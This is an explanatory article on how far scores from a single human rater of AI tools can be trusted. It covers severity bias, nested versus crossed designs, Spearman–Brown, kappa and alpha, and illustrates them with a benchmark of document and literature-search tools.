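# When one person rates an AI tool: how far intent-match and usability scores can be trusted, and how to reduce rater bias

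## What it means for one person to rate an AI tool

People often compare AI tools by scoring them. A rater types the same request into several tools, reads the outputs, and scores each tool on qualities such as intent match (how far an output meets the need behind the request) or usability (how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can use the tool for a given purpose). A study in which each tool's scores come from one person is a single-rater evaluation. It is cheap and quick to run, but a score depends on the rater as well as the tool, and with only one rater it is hard to separate their effects.

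### A benchmark with one rater per tool

Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold published a benchmark of AI tools for researchers in May 2026. Half of it covered tools that answer questions about uploaded documents: Humata, AskYourPDF, ScienceOS, PDF.ai and ChatPDF. Two raters, with bachelor's degrees in psychology and sociology, did the scoring between June and August 2025, and each tool had only one rater. The rater uploaded psychology papers (most of them on emotional processes in people with borderline personality disorder), entered a fixed set of prompts with no follow-up questions, and compared each answer with one the team had settled on beforehand.

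Marks ran from 1, for an incorrect or incomplete output, to 5, for a correct and complete one. For intent match, 5 meant the response fitted the thematic context of the user's need, 3 meant it fitted partially, and 1 meant it did not fit. The scoring guide did not define 2 or 4, so the rater had to judge when to give them. Each tool got one intent-match mark for its answers to six factual prompts, such as what the facial feedback hypothesis is or where a study recruited its participants.

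PDF.ai scored 4 and the other four tools scored 3, a spread of one point. In a typical fault, a tool was asked which earlier research agreed with a paper's findings and gave an answer that was on topic but left out the studies the paper named, or replaced them with irrelevant ones from the same paper. The raters divided the tools between them (a nested design) instead of each scoring all five (a crossed design), so the 4 and some of the 3s may have come from different people.

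The other half of the benchmark tested five tools that search the literature: ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity, You.com and Consensus. One rater, with a degree in sociology, scored all of them between November 2025 and January 2026. The rater asked each tool whether emotional contagion (catching other people's feelings) works differently in people with borderline personality disorder than in healthy people, then repeated the question in a fresh conversation to see whether the same sources came back. DeepSeek listed no sources because the prompt hadn't explicitly asked for any, so it was left out of the comparison.

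For the remaining four, the rater narrowed the tool's list to the sources a researcher could use. A usable source had to exist, be scientific and peer-reviewed, and score at least 3 out of 5 for intent match.

| Tool | Sources listed | Left after removing duplicates | Scientific | Usable, with intent match of 3 or more | Overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 82 | 23 | 19 | 19 | 17.6% |
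| ChatGPT | 17 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 25.0% |
| Perplexity | 71 | 68 | 63 | 15 | 11.8% |
| Consensus | 50 | 50 | 50 | 14 | 28.0% |

The counts of usable sources are less solid than the counts of scientific sources because they depend on one person's judgment of how well each source fits the question. That rater read Perplexity's 63 scientific sources and Consensus's 50, and decided that only 15 and 14 met the intent-match threshold of at least a partial fit. You.com lost no sources at this step, so the rater's decisions moved it from third place by scientific sources to first place by usable ones.

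Precision, the share of sources that were usable after duplicates were removed, was 83% for You.com, 78% for ChatGPT, 28% for Consensus and 22% for Perplexity. In *Better AI Search Rubrics* (2026), the librarian Aaron Tay recommends precision as a rough test of search tools, but warns that the percentage is another subjective impression without clear criteria for relevance and, ideally, several assessors.

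You.com's count fell from 82 sources to 23 because 59 entries repeated a source already on the list, usually under a different web address. Anyone could confirm this by opening the links. The overlap between runs can also be checked. It is a Jaccard index, the number of sources that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two lists of 50 with 22 sources in common contain 78 different sources between them, so their overlap is 22 divided by 78, or 28%, which is about Consensus's result. Two people working from the same lists should get the same figure, whatever they think of the sources.

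An objective proxy is a measure that someone gets by counting, timing or checking and uses in place of an opinion. The duplicate count and the overlap qualify, and so does the usable-source count, except for its last step. The "scientific" column is only partly objective, because the rater had to decide whether a journal was credible, and some of the listed sources came from predatory journals, which charge authors and skimp on review.

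Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold used only one rater per tool because they lacked resources. They call this a significant source of bias, especially for subjective metrics such as usability, and consider objective metrics such as the duplicate count less prone to bias and human error. They add that the intent behind the same prompt may vary greatly between users. They want future studies to apply the same approach with several raters.

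### What the two scores are meant to capture

The benchmark defines intent match as the extent to which a response addresses the underlying information need that the prompt expresses. A one-sentence prompt expresses that need only partly, so the rater has to fill in the rest. For the question about emotional contagion, someone planning a systematic review would probably also want papers on affective contagion, emotional synchrony and shared emotions, which researchers in the field also write about, but a student looking for a few solid references might not. Tay points out that an undergraduate and a librarian supporting a systematic review want different things from a search tool, and that a score sheet that doesn't specify the user can end up reflecting its designer's priorities. Two careful raters could therefore give a paper on emotional synchrony a 4 and a 2 without either making a mistake.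 The rater may also be judging someone else's need, in which case the score is a third-party judgment rather than the first-party judgment of the person who asked.

The ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability in terms of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time and effort, relative to the results. Satisfaction is how well their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

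The definition applies to particular users with particular goals in a particular setting, and the standard explicitly describes usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. Strictly, then, "the usability of ChatPDF" is incomplete unless it specifies the users, their goals and the setting. Brooke's *SUS* (2013) gives the example of the original Unix command line, whose two-letter commands many people would call unusable. Those short commands suited the computer scientists who built it, because they worked on noisy teletypes that ran at ten characters a second.

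Brooke also wrote the best-known usability questionnaire, the System Usability Scale. Users mark how much they agree with ten statements, and their answers yield a score from 0 to 100. The score reflects how users perceive a system, so it mostly measures satisfaction and doesn't show whether they completed their tasks. Brooke cites work by Tullis and Stetson in which 8 to 12 users were enough for reliable results, so even this quick method needs a small group.

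In Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold's evaluation of the document tools, raters wrote down what they noticed while working instead of filling in a questionnaire. They noted that PDF.ai sometimes gave an error when they tried to upload several papers at once, that it was unclear how to start a new chat there, and that all four of the other tools let them copy an answer with one click. These are useful notes from people who spent days with the software, but they record only one user's experience of each tool.

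By contrast, *User-centric AI* (Alabduljabbar, 2024) applied the same three ISO components to 11,549 app-store reviews of five AI apps. Software scored the sentiment of each review, and ChatGPT scored highest, with a combined usability score of 0.504 among Android users, compared with 0.016 for Gemini. No single reviewer could change those scores much, but nobody controlled what the reviewers had been trying to do or who chose to write a review.

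### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for planning evaluations of systems that people and AI use together, divides reliability into stability over time, equivalence between versions of an evaluation, and consistency among questions meant to measure the same thing. When a person does the measuring, reliability can be checked by having the same person score the same outputs again later (intra-rater agreement) or by having somebody else score them (inter-rater agreement).

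The benchmark reports neither for its intent-match marks. Its second run of each search tested the tools' consistency, not the rater's.

Inter-rater reliability can't be calculated with only one rater. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for AI agents that score with one fixed automatic rule, where "no second rater exists and reliability is undefined". The same is true of a lone human rater, who, unlike a fixed rule, may also rate the same output differently on another day.

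Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is said to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, describes how researchers start with a loose background concept, narrow it to a precise definition, and then choose indicators or procedures that produce the scores. Part of the concept can be lost at each step. In the benchmark, the background concept is roughly "the tool understood what I wanted", the definition is the one about underlying information needs, and the procedure is a single mark for six factual prompts. PDF.ai got the highest intent-match score, but when the rater asked it to compare several papers, it got a 1, with the explanation that its responses did not correspond to the user's intent. The comparison prompts counted towards another metric, so the intent-match score covers less than its name suggests.

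Ma and colleagues write that "Measures can be reliable but still not be valid." This applies to objective proxies too. For example, in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier review had assembled 102 such articles, so the team could count how many each tool found by matching titles and identifiers, without relying on anyone's opinion. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code found 42 and 15 of them, respectively. When the first author signed in to a university library and ran the same prompt again, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79.

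Both counts for Codex are correct, but 42 measures what Codex can find for someone without journal subscriptions. A reader who took it as a measure of how well Codex searches would have been badly wrong. Al Kalbani and colleagues concluded that the numbers were low more because of limited access to the articles than because of the tools' ability.

Measurement error is the gap between the score somebody records and the thing the score is meant to represent. It comes in two forms, and a rough way to write it is:

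recorded mark = mark the output deserves + bias + random error

Bias shifts a rater's scores in a consistent direction, while random error changes unpredictably from one occasion to the next. Suppose an answer deserves a 4. A strict rater who habitually marks one point low gives it a 3 today and a 3 next week, while an erratic rater gives it a 3 today and a 5 next week. Asking each of them to score it twice would reveal the erratic rater's error but not the strict rater's, because the strict rater's two scores match. Strictness is only one source of bias. Ma and colleagues mention that confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first value one sees) can distort an evaluation with human participants.

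Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold rightly call a single rater a source of bias, but a single rater also adds random error, and so does the tool. Generative AI tools can give inconsistent outputs for the same input, according to *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for using and testing AI in literature reviews (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026). In the benchmark's repeat searches, no tool's two lists overlapped by more than 28%. The source counts in the table come only from the first run, so even a flawless rater would presumably have recorded different counts on another day.

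### Why there is so often only one rater

It's hard to know how many published scores come from a single rater, partly because many papers don't report agreement between raters. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no inter-rater statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover known failure modes, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Larger groups of participants are unusual. Ma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers on human-AI systems, and five had more than 30 participants.

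Money and time explain much of this. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold's raters had limited weekly hours and needed several days for each tool. A second rater for every tool would have roughly doubled the scoring work. Ma and colleagues observe that subject experts can give more reliable judgments than non-experts but cost more and take longer, and Tay says much the same about proper usability testing.

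Qualified raters are also hard to find. Judging whether a source answers a question about emotional contagion takes some knowledge of the research, and the team picked that question because one of its members had already explored the literature in 2023. Similarly, the document tools were given papers on borderline personality disorder because one of the evaluators had the background to judge the answers. This is sensible, but it ties the evaluation to whoever has the knowledge. Al Kalbani and colleagues note that testing an AI-written synthesis requires a fully known set of articles and reviewers who know the field well enough to catch a plausible-sounding error, and that recent studies rarely have both. They found two such reviewers for their own syntheses, one of whom was the original review's lead author.

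Other fields routinely have a second person make the same judgments. Deciding which sources are relevant to a question is a standard step in a systematic review, and Kitchenham and colleagues report that two or more reviewers usually select the sources independently and then calculate how far they agreed. For tests of AI tools, they recommend comparing the output with the results of at least two human researchers. One person alone made a similar decision when setting the benchmark's intent-match threshold.

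New models come out so quickly that a slower, better-staffed study is less attractive. The document tools in the benchmark all ran on GPT-4, and nine months passed between the last of their ratings and publication. By the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues were testing tools built on GPT-5.6 Sol. New models come with a version number and an announcement, but Kitchenham and colleagues worry more about the layer around the model (safety filters, hidden instructions, file processing and the interface), which a company can change daily or even hourly without telling anyone.

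Saving the outputs avoids part of this problem. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold's raters kept every answer from the document tools in spreadsheets, so a second person could still score those answers for intent match. Usability is harder to rate later, because a second rater would need to use the tool itself, and the version the first rater used may no longer exist.

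## Measurement theory: what one score contains and what a second rater adds

A rater's bias can affect every tool alike, or it can affect one tool more than the rest. The difference matters when someone compares tools, so measurement theorists give each kind of bias its own term:

score = overall mean + tool quality + rater severity + particular liking + residual error

The overall mean is the average score over all tools and all raters. Tool quality is how far a tool's average score would be above or below that mean if a very large number of people rated it. Rater severity is a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do, and it is negative for strict raters and positive for lenient ones. Particular liking, which statisticians call the rater-by-tool interaction, is the amount one rater adds to or subtracts from one tool's score for reasons other raters don't share.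 Residual error covers everything else, such as a prompt that happened to suit the tool or a hesitation between 3 and 4.

Suppose the overall mean is 3.2 and a rater gives a tool a 4. The tool may be 0.8 points better than average. Or it may be an average tool whose rater is 0.5 points more lenient than most people and adds another 0.3 because they like its concise answers. With only the 4, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Comparing the tool with another may or may not settle the question, depending on who scored each tool.

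### Nested and crossed designs

If one person scores tool A and another scores tool B, subtracting the scores gives:

A − B = difference in quality + difference in severity + difference in liking + difference in residual error

In a nested design like this, we can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap comes from quality and how much from severity. In a crossed design, the same person's severity affects both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Particular liking doesn't cancel, because a rater's liking for A can differ from their liking for B.

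Raters can differ greatly in severity. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams' creative decisions with and without AI, four raters scored the same 148 submissions. The strictest gave an average of 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36. Because all four scored every submission, these differences cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. If the strictest rater had scored one team and the most lenient another, two equally good teams would have scored about 2.3 points apart.

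The document half of the opening benchmark, Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold's *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026), used a nested design, with each tool scored by only one of two raters. PDF.ai led the other four tools by one point for intent match, but the benchmark doesn't report which rater scored which tool. If the same rater scored PDF.ai and ChatPDF, for example, a difference in severity between the raters can't explain the gap between those two tools. It may explain the whole gap between PDF.ai and any tool the other rater scored. Publishing which rater scored each tool would be easy and would let readers pick out the comparisons between tools scored by the same rater.

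One person rated all the literature-search tools (a crossed design), so the rater's severity would cancel in a comparison of average marks. It doesn't cancel in the counts of usable sources, because those depend on a cut-off. If many of the 48 scientific sources from Perplexity that the rater turned down were borderline, a slightly more lenient rater would have accepted many of them, while You.com's count would have stayed the same because all its scientific sources had already passed.

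### Why more prompts don't replace more raters

A lone rater can get a steadier result by trying more prompts, which reduces residual error because lucky and unlucky answers average out. More prompts don't reduce the effects of severity or particular liking, because these stay the same from prompt to prompt.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that severity has a variance of 0.25 across raters, particular liking has a variance of 0.09, and the residual error on one prompt has a variance of 1.0. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a typical rater here is half a point stricter or more lenient than average.) Two tools are equally good, and each gets the average of its scores on six prompts. The variance of the difference between them is:

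- nested, one rater per tool: 2 × (0.25 + 0.09 + 1.0/6) = 1.01
- crossed, one rater for both tools: 2 × (0.09 + 1.0/6) = 0.51

The square roots give standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.72 points. With three crossed raters, the variance of 0.51 falls to a third of that value, and the standard deviation falls to 0.41.

| Who scores the two tools | 6 prompts | 60 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
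| A different rater for each tool | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| One rater for both | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Three raters for both | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Three raters with six prompts do slightly better than one rater with unlimited prompts. The bottom row is somewhat optimistic because it relies on residual errors being independent between raters. If a tool happens to do well on one prompt, all three raters see the same good answer, and only more prompts will average out that luck.

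With these variances and normally distributed errors, two equal tools would differ by a point or more about 32% of the time in the nested design, 16% of the time with a single crossed rater, and less than 2% of the time with three crossed raters. Nobody has measured the variances in the opening benchmark, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, but they show that raters alone could easily produce a one-point gap on six prompts. The benchmark also condensed six answers into one whole-number mark, so a 3 and a 4 might stand for impressions much less than a point apart.

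Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found the same problem in real data. They asked eight language models to summarise the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. Differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in scores, differences between sentences for 18.8%, and differences between models for 0.7%.

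The usual statistical test compares the differences between models with the residual error, and by that test 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. But that result applies only to these three raters. To draw a conclusion about raters in general, we have to compare the differences between models with the raters' disagreements about the models, and by that test none of the 28 pairs differed significantly. Removing one rater changed the winning model in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which two raters remained.

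Part of the reason was that the raters responded differently to length. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for longer strings. This is an example of particular liking, since using many emojis raised a model's scores from the first rater but had no clear effect on its scores from the second.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that no number of sentences would make a three-rater ranking reliable by the usual standard, and that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the sentences they had. Even 27 may be too few, because the raters' disagreements about the models were larger than the differences between the models' averages. In that situation, the standard estimate of real differences between models is zero, and if the models don't differ, no panel can rank them reliably.

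Software packages can easily hide this problem because they often treat each rating as independent evidence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. They compared a simulated model with a slightly worsened copy, using 5,000 ratings. The p-value for accuracy (the probability of a difference this large if the models were equal) was 0.019 when they ignored that each person had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together.

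Their results also show why scoring each output once is less of a problem than having one person do all the scoring. In a set of 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 people, the most efficient way to detect a difference in accuracy was to collect one rating per comment and cover more comments. That worked because differences in severity and preference could average out across many raters, which wouldn't have happened if one person had rated the same number of comments.

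### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating these variances and using them to plan a study. Researchers estimate each variance from a small crossed study, then predict how reliable other combinations of raters and prompts would be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method with artificial data in which three human raters and three language models each score the same 120 written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5.

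The theory distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error can change the order of the items, so it includes particular liking and residual error. Absolute error also includes severity, which moves all of one rater's scores up or down together. Each kind has its own reliability coefficient:

G = quality variance / (quality variance + relative error variance)

Φ = quality variance / (quality variance + absolute error variance)

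G applies to ranking items, and Φ (phi) applies when the level of a score matters, as with a pass mark or a comparison with another study's scores. For the human raters, Kishore put the variance of quality at 0.871, severity at 0.145, and liking and residual error together at 0.391. For one rater, G is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69, and Φ, which also includes severity in the error, is 0.62. Averaging three raters' scores divides the error variance by three, which raises G to 0.87 and Φ to 0.83.

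Liking and residual error appear as one figure there because each person scored each request only once. They would also be inseparable if a second person gave each document tool in the opening benchmark one overall score for intent match. Several scores from the same rater for the same tool, for example one per prompt, are needed to separate a lasting preference for that tool from a passing error.

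Having the same rater score the same outputs again is a limited check. In Kishore's example, a language model rated the same requests five times with the same instructions and agreed with itself almost perfectly (about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But G for one such score was only 0.74 when other models and other wordings of the instructions counted as equally acceptable, and averaging all five runs raised it to just 0.78. Similarly, a person who gives the same marks a week later is consistent, but other raters may still score the outputs differently.

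Whether a rater's personal liking for a tool counts as error depends on what the scores are used to claim. Kishore distinguishes what statisticians call random raters, who stand in for a larger group, from fixed raters, whose own judgments are of interest. A librarian who tests five tools to choose one for herself is a fixed rater. If she likes ChatPDF for reasons nobody else shares, that's a good reason for her to choose it, but the same liking becomes error if she publishes the scores as advice to other librarians.

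### When raters overlap only partly

A fully crossed design can require a lot of rating, and it may be enough for raters to score some of the same items. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored recordings from every fortnightly batch, working alone until 21 May, when a second reviewer joined and began scoring about half of each batch. The second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, and the agent's improvement seemed to level off when he started. After adjusting for this difference in strictness, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

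The adjustment was possible because both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so they were judging the same agent at the same time. A lasting gap between their averages therefore had to come from the reviewers, provided that neither got harder interviews and neither became stricter or more lenient over time. If one reviewer had completely replaced the other, no calculation could have separated the change of reviewer from a change in the agent.

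The two raters of the document tools could have used the same idea by both scoring one tool, say Humata, and taking the gap between their scores as the difference in severity. One shared tool gives an imprecise estimate, though, because the gap also contains each rater's liking for Humata and their residual errors. With the illustrative variances from earlier, a corrected comparison has a variance of 4 × (0.09 + 1.0/6), or a standard deviation of 1.01 points. The uncorrected standard deviation was also 1.01, so the correction would add as much error as it removed. Zhang and Esposito had nine overlapping batches and far more recordings. With only five tools, it makes more sense for both raters to score all of them.

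### How quickly extra raters help

If researchers know how reliable one rater's scores are, they can predict the reliability of an average over several raters with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters, and r is the single-rater reliability, the share of the variance in one person's scores that reflects real differences between the items. An example is r = 0.30, the highest value that Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues found for any of the 18 qualities they studied in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026).

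| Raters averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The second rater adds 0.16 to reliability, while the sixth and seventh together add 0.07. Adding a second rater to a single-rater evaluation therefore gives the largest gain for the effort, but when individual judgments are this unreliable, more than half of the variance in the two raters' average is still error.

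Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many raters to recruit. For *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) wanted a reliability of at least 0.75 for ratings of how creative AI-made drawings were. Their pilot of 30 drawings gave a single-rater reliability of 0.33, which meant they would need seven raters. A pilot that small could easily be wrong, so they planned for the low end of its margin of error, 0.21, and collected 12 ratings per drawing. In the full study, single-rater reliability was 0.25, and the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80. Seven raters would have given about 0.70, below the target.

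The formula assumes that additional raters are as reliable as the existing ones and that all the raters are just as closely correlated with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) therefore treats its own Spearman–Brown figure, for a panel of five language models from different companies, as an upper bound. The formula also can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If they all favour long answers, their scores will agree partly for that reason, and averaging will preserve the bias.

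### Choosing a measure of agreement

Once two people have scored the same outputs, there are several ways to measure their agreement, and these can give very different results. Suppose one rater gives four outputs scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Suited to | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look at labels or categories | 0% |
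| Cohen's kappa | Two raters sorting the same items into unordered categories | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | Two raters using an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | Two or more raters, with or without missing ratings | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Numerical scores whose level matters | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Numerical scores that only need to compare items | 1.00 |

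Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same score. It's easy to understand, but James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that it doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two raters who said yes to nearly everything without reading it would agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

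Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches as equally serious, whether the two scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5, so it is a poor choice for a five-point scale.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so on a five-point scale a one-point disagreement carries a sixteenth of the penalty of a four-point disagreement. This is a natural choice when two people have each scored every output for intent match from 1 to 5.

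Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, so alpha can be used with categories, ranks or numbers. It also allows for more than two raters and for missing scores, for example when a second rater has time for only half of the outputs.

The intraclass correlation treats scores as numbers and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between the items. Its absolute-agreement form counts severity as error, but its consistency form doesn't, which is why the example gives 1.00. A third form, called one-way, is for studies in which different people rate different items, so severity can't be separated from other error. James adds that each form has one version for a single rater's scores and another for the average of several raters, and that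 if a report omits which version was used, unreliable individual scores can look dependable.

An ordinary correlation doesn't measure agreement, because it stays the same when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Sadab and Sakhawat at first described correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 between their emoji raters as "low but positive agreement". But the raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, and Krippendorff's alpha, which takes such differences into account, was 0.014. In *Too Late to Prune*, alpha was also close to zero, although the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. The low alpha is good reason to be cautious about interpreting one rater's score by itself, but it understates how well the scores compare teams, because every rater scored every team.

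Studies often seem to use statistics that don't fit their design. In his survey of 55 papers on AI agents, Caban judged that about 80% reported a statistic that didn't fit, reported one incompletely or reported none. He also had three language models code the same papers. Caban and the models largely agreed on whether a paper had reported any chance-corrected statistic, with an alpha of 0.834. When they judged whether the statistic was suitable, the share of papers with a problem ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% across the four coders.

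### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most items. Suppose two people decide whether each of 50 sources fits a question, and they agree on 42 (84%). Their kappa still depends on how often they say yes.

| | Both say yes to 88% | Both say yes to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the source | 40 | 21 |
| Both reject it | 2 | 21 |
| Only one accepts it | 8 | 8 |
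| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78.9% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

In the first column, both raters would say yes by chance 0.88 × 0.88 of the time and both would say no 0.12 × 0.12 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 78.9%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.24. In the second column, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.68.

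Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some see it as a reason to use another measure. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.80 for the first column and 0.68 for the second. Kappa's low value is still a useful warning, because the raters in the first column each rejected six sources, but only two were the same. If the purpose is to weed out bad sources, these raters aren't doing it consistently, and an AC1 of 0.80 would hide that. Reporting the counts along with the coefficient lets readers see both the high overall agreement and the inconsistent rejections.

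Fifty items are also too few to estimate agreement precisely. By a common approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.24 runs from about −0.24 to 0.72. James recommends reporting such intervals for every measure of agreement.

A second rater for the opening benchmark would face both problems when scoring the document tools. The first rater gave PDF.ai a 4 and the other four tools 3s. Suppose the second rater gave the 4 to ChatPDF instead and 3s to the rest. The raters would match on three of the five tools and differ by one point on the other two, yet kappa would be −0.25. Five scores that are nearly all the same can't show whether two people agree, so the second rater should score the answers to individual prompts.

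The literature search offers better data for estimating agreement between raters. The rater judged 141 scientific sources and accepted 55 (39%). If a second rater accepted a similar share and agreed with the first on 84% of the sources, kappa would be about 0.66, and the number of sources would make that estimate reasonably precise.

### What agreement can't show

None of these coefficients can show how reliable the scores are if the evaluation has ended with one score per output from one person. A rater's qualifications, a detailed scoring guide and a careful procedure may improve the scores, but they don't show how far another person would agree.

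Even very good agreement doesn't prove that raters are measuring the right thing. To demonstrate this, Kishore made the language models in the artificial data favor longer requests more than the human raters did. The models' combined scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met the usual standards for agreement. The bias showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. The gap grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length.

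Raters can also be consistent about something other than the tools. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyses ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote from the same 100 articles. Crowd workers' scores differed clearly between articles, but differences between systems explained only about 1% of the variance in their scores, no more than chance would produce. For expert raters, differences between systems explained 18% to 34%. Crowd workers' agreement about articles would raise a coefficient calculated over all 1,600 summaries, even though their scores were useless for choosing a system.

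Raters can also agree closely for bad reasons. James mentions oversimplified guidelines, tight deadlines that lead to superficial judgments, and experts who share blind spots. A panel can likewise agree closely that a tool was pleasant to use and miss that it failed at the task.

### Disagreement as error or information

Low agreement is harder to interpret than high agreement, and researchers disagree about what it means. One view is that each output has a correct score, which raters miss because of inattention, fatigue or poor instructions. On this view, the remedy is to improve the instructions, train the raters and average their scores to reduce the remaining error. The benchmark's scale gives this view some support because it doesn't define 2 and 4, so two people could have disagreed merely because they interpreted those scores differently.

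Others argue that averaging discards useful information. Pandita and colleagues describe the common practice of collecting three to five ratings per item and merging them into one "gold" label, which treats all disagreement as noise. Critics of the practice, who call their approach perspectivism, want researchers to publish the individual ratings, especially on subjects such as hate speech, where people from different backgrounds can have good reasons to judge differently. Intent-match ratings can also differ for good reason, because users can have different needs behind the same prompt. If half of them would rate an answer 5 and half would rate it 1, the average is 3, a score that none of them would give.

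In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) distinguish tasks where disagreement means a rater is wrong from tasks where it can be valid. If radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, at least one of them is wrong, but disagreement about whether a joke is funny can be valid. For subjective tasks like judging jokes, they prove that scoring a system against one randomly chosen rater gives the right result on average, while a majority vote can give a biased one because it erases the minority's view. They recommend scoring the system against each rater separately and then averaging the results.

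This is the strongest theoretical support for single ratings, but it gives little support to a typical single-rater evaluation. It assumes a rater drawn at random from the people whose opinions matter, and the person who designs and runs a comparison of AI tools is rarely chosen that way. A result that is right on average can also be far off in any one case, which is why Resnick and colleagues want as many raters as are available.

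The dispute is mainly about one term in the score equation, particular liking. Severity and residual error are a nuisance on either view when someone is comparing tools. If a rater marks a search tool down because it misses papers on emotional synchrony, and she needs those papers for a systematic review, her low score is useful to other reviewers. Having her score the tool again would help distinguish a lasting judgment from a slip.

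A consistent preference isn't necessarily relevant, however. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, one rater's ranking of the models correlated at 0.95 with how many emojis they used, so that rater was clearly consistent. But the question was how well the emojis captured the emotion of a sentence, and a preference for longer strings doesn't answer it. To learn from disagreement, researchers therefore need to know why raters disagreed, which means asking them for their reasons and intended use as well as their scores. They also need several raters, since one person's scores can't show how widely opinions vary.

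### The dispute over fixed cut-offs

To judge whether raters agree enough, researchers often use Landis and Koch's 1977 table, which calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. For Krippendorff's alpha, common thresholds are 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.800 for firm ones. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes alpha above 0.667 as acceptable and above 0.800 as high, and reports 0.81 for its three raters.

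Caban defends cut-offs but wants them to depend on what's at stake. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory tests of what a system can do, 0.70 for scores of safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. He rejects the Landis and Koch table for AI evaluation because Landis and Koch made it for behavioural research. The case for fixed cut-offs is mainly practical, since researchers who can choose their standard after seeing the result can make almost any level of agreement sound adequate.

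Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider fixed agreement thresholds unreasonable for subjective judgments by people with varied backgrounds. They note that agreement is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 when people judge user satisfaction or state preferences, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when they judge whether online comments are toxic. A threshold of 0.67 would rule out most research on these questions, however carefully done.

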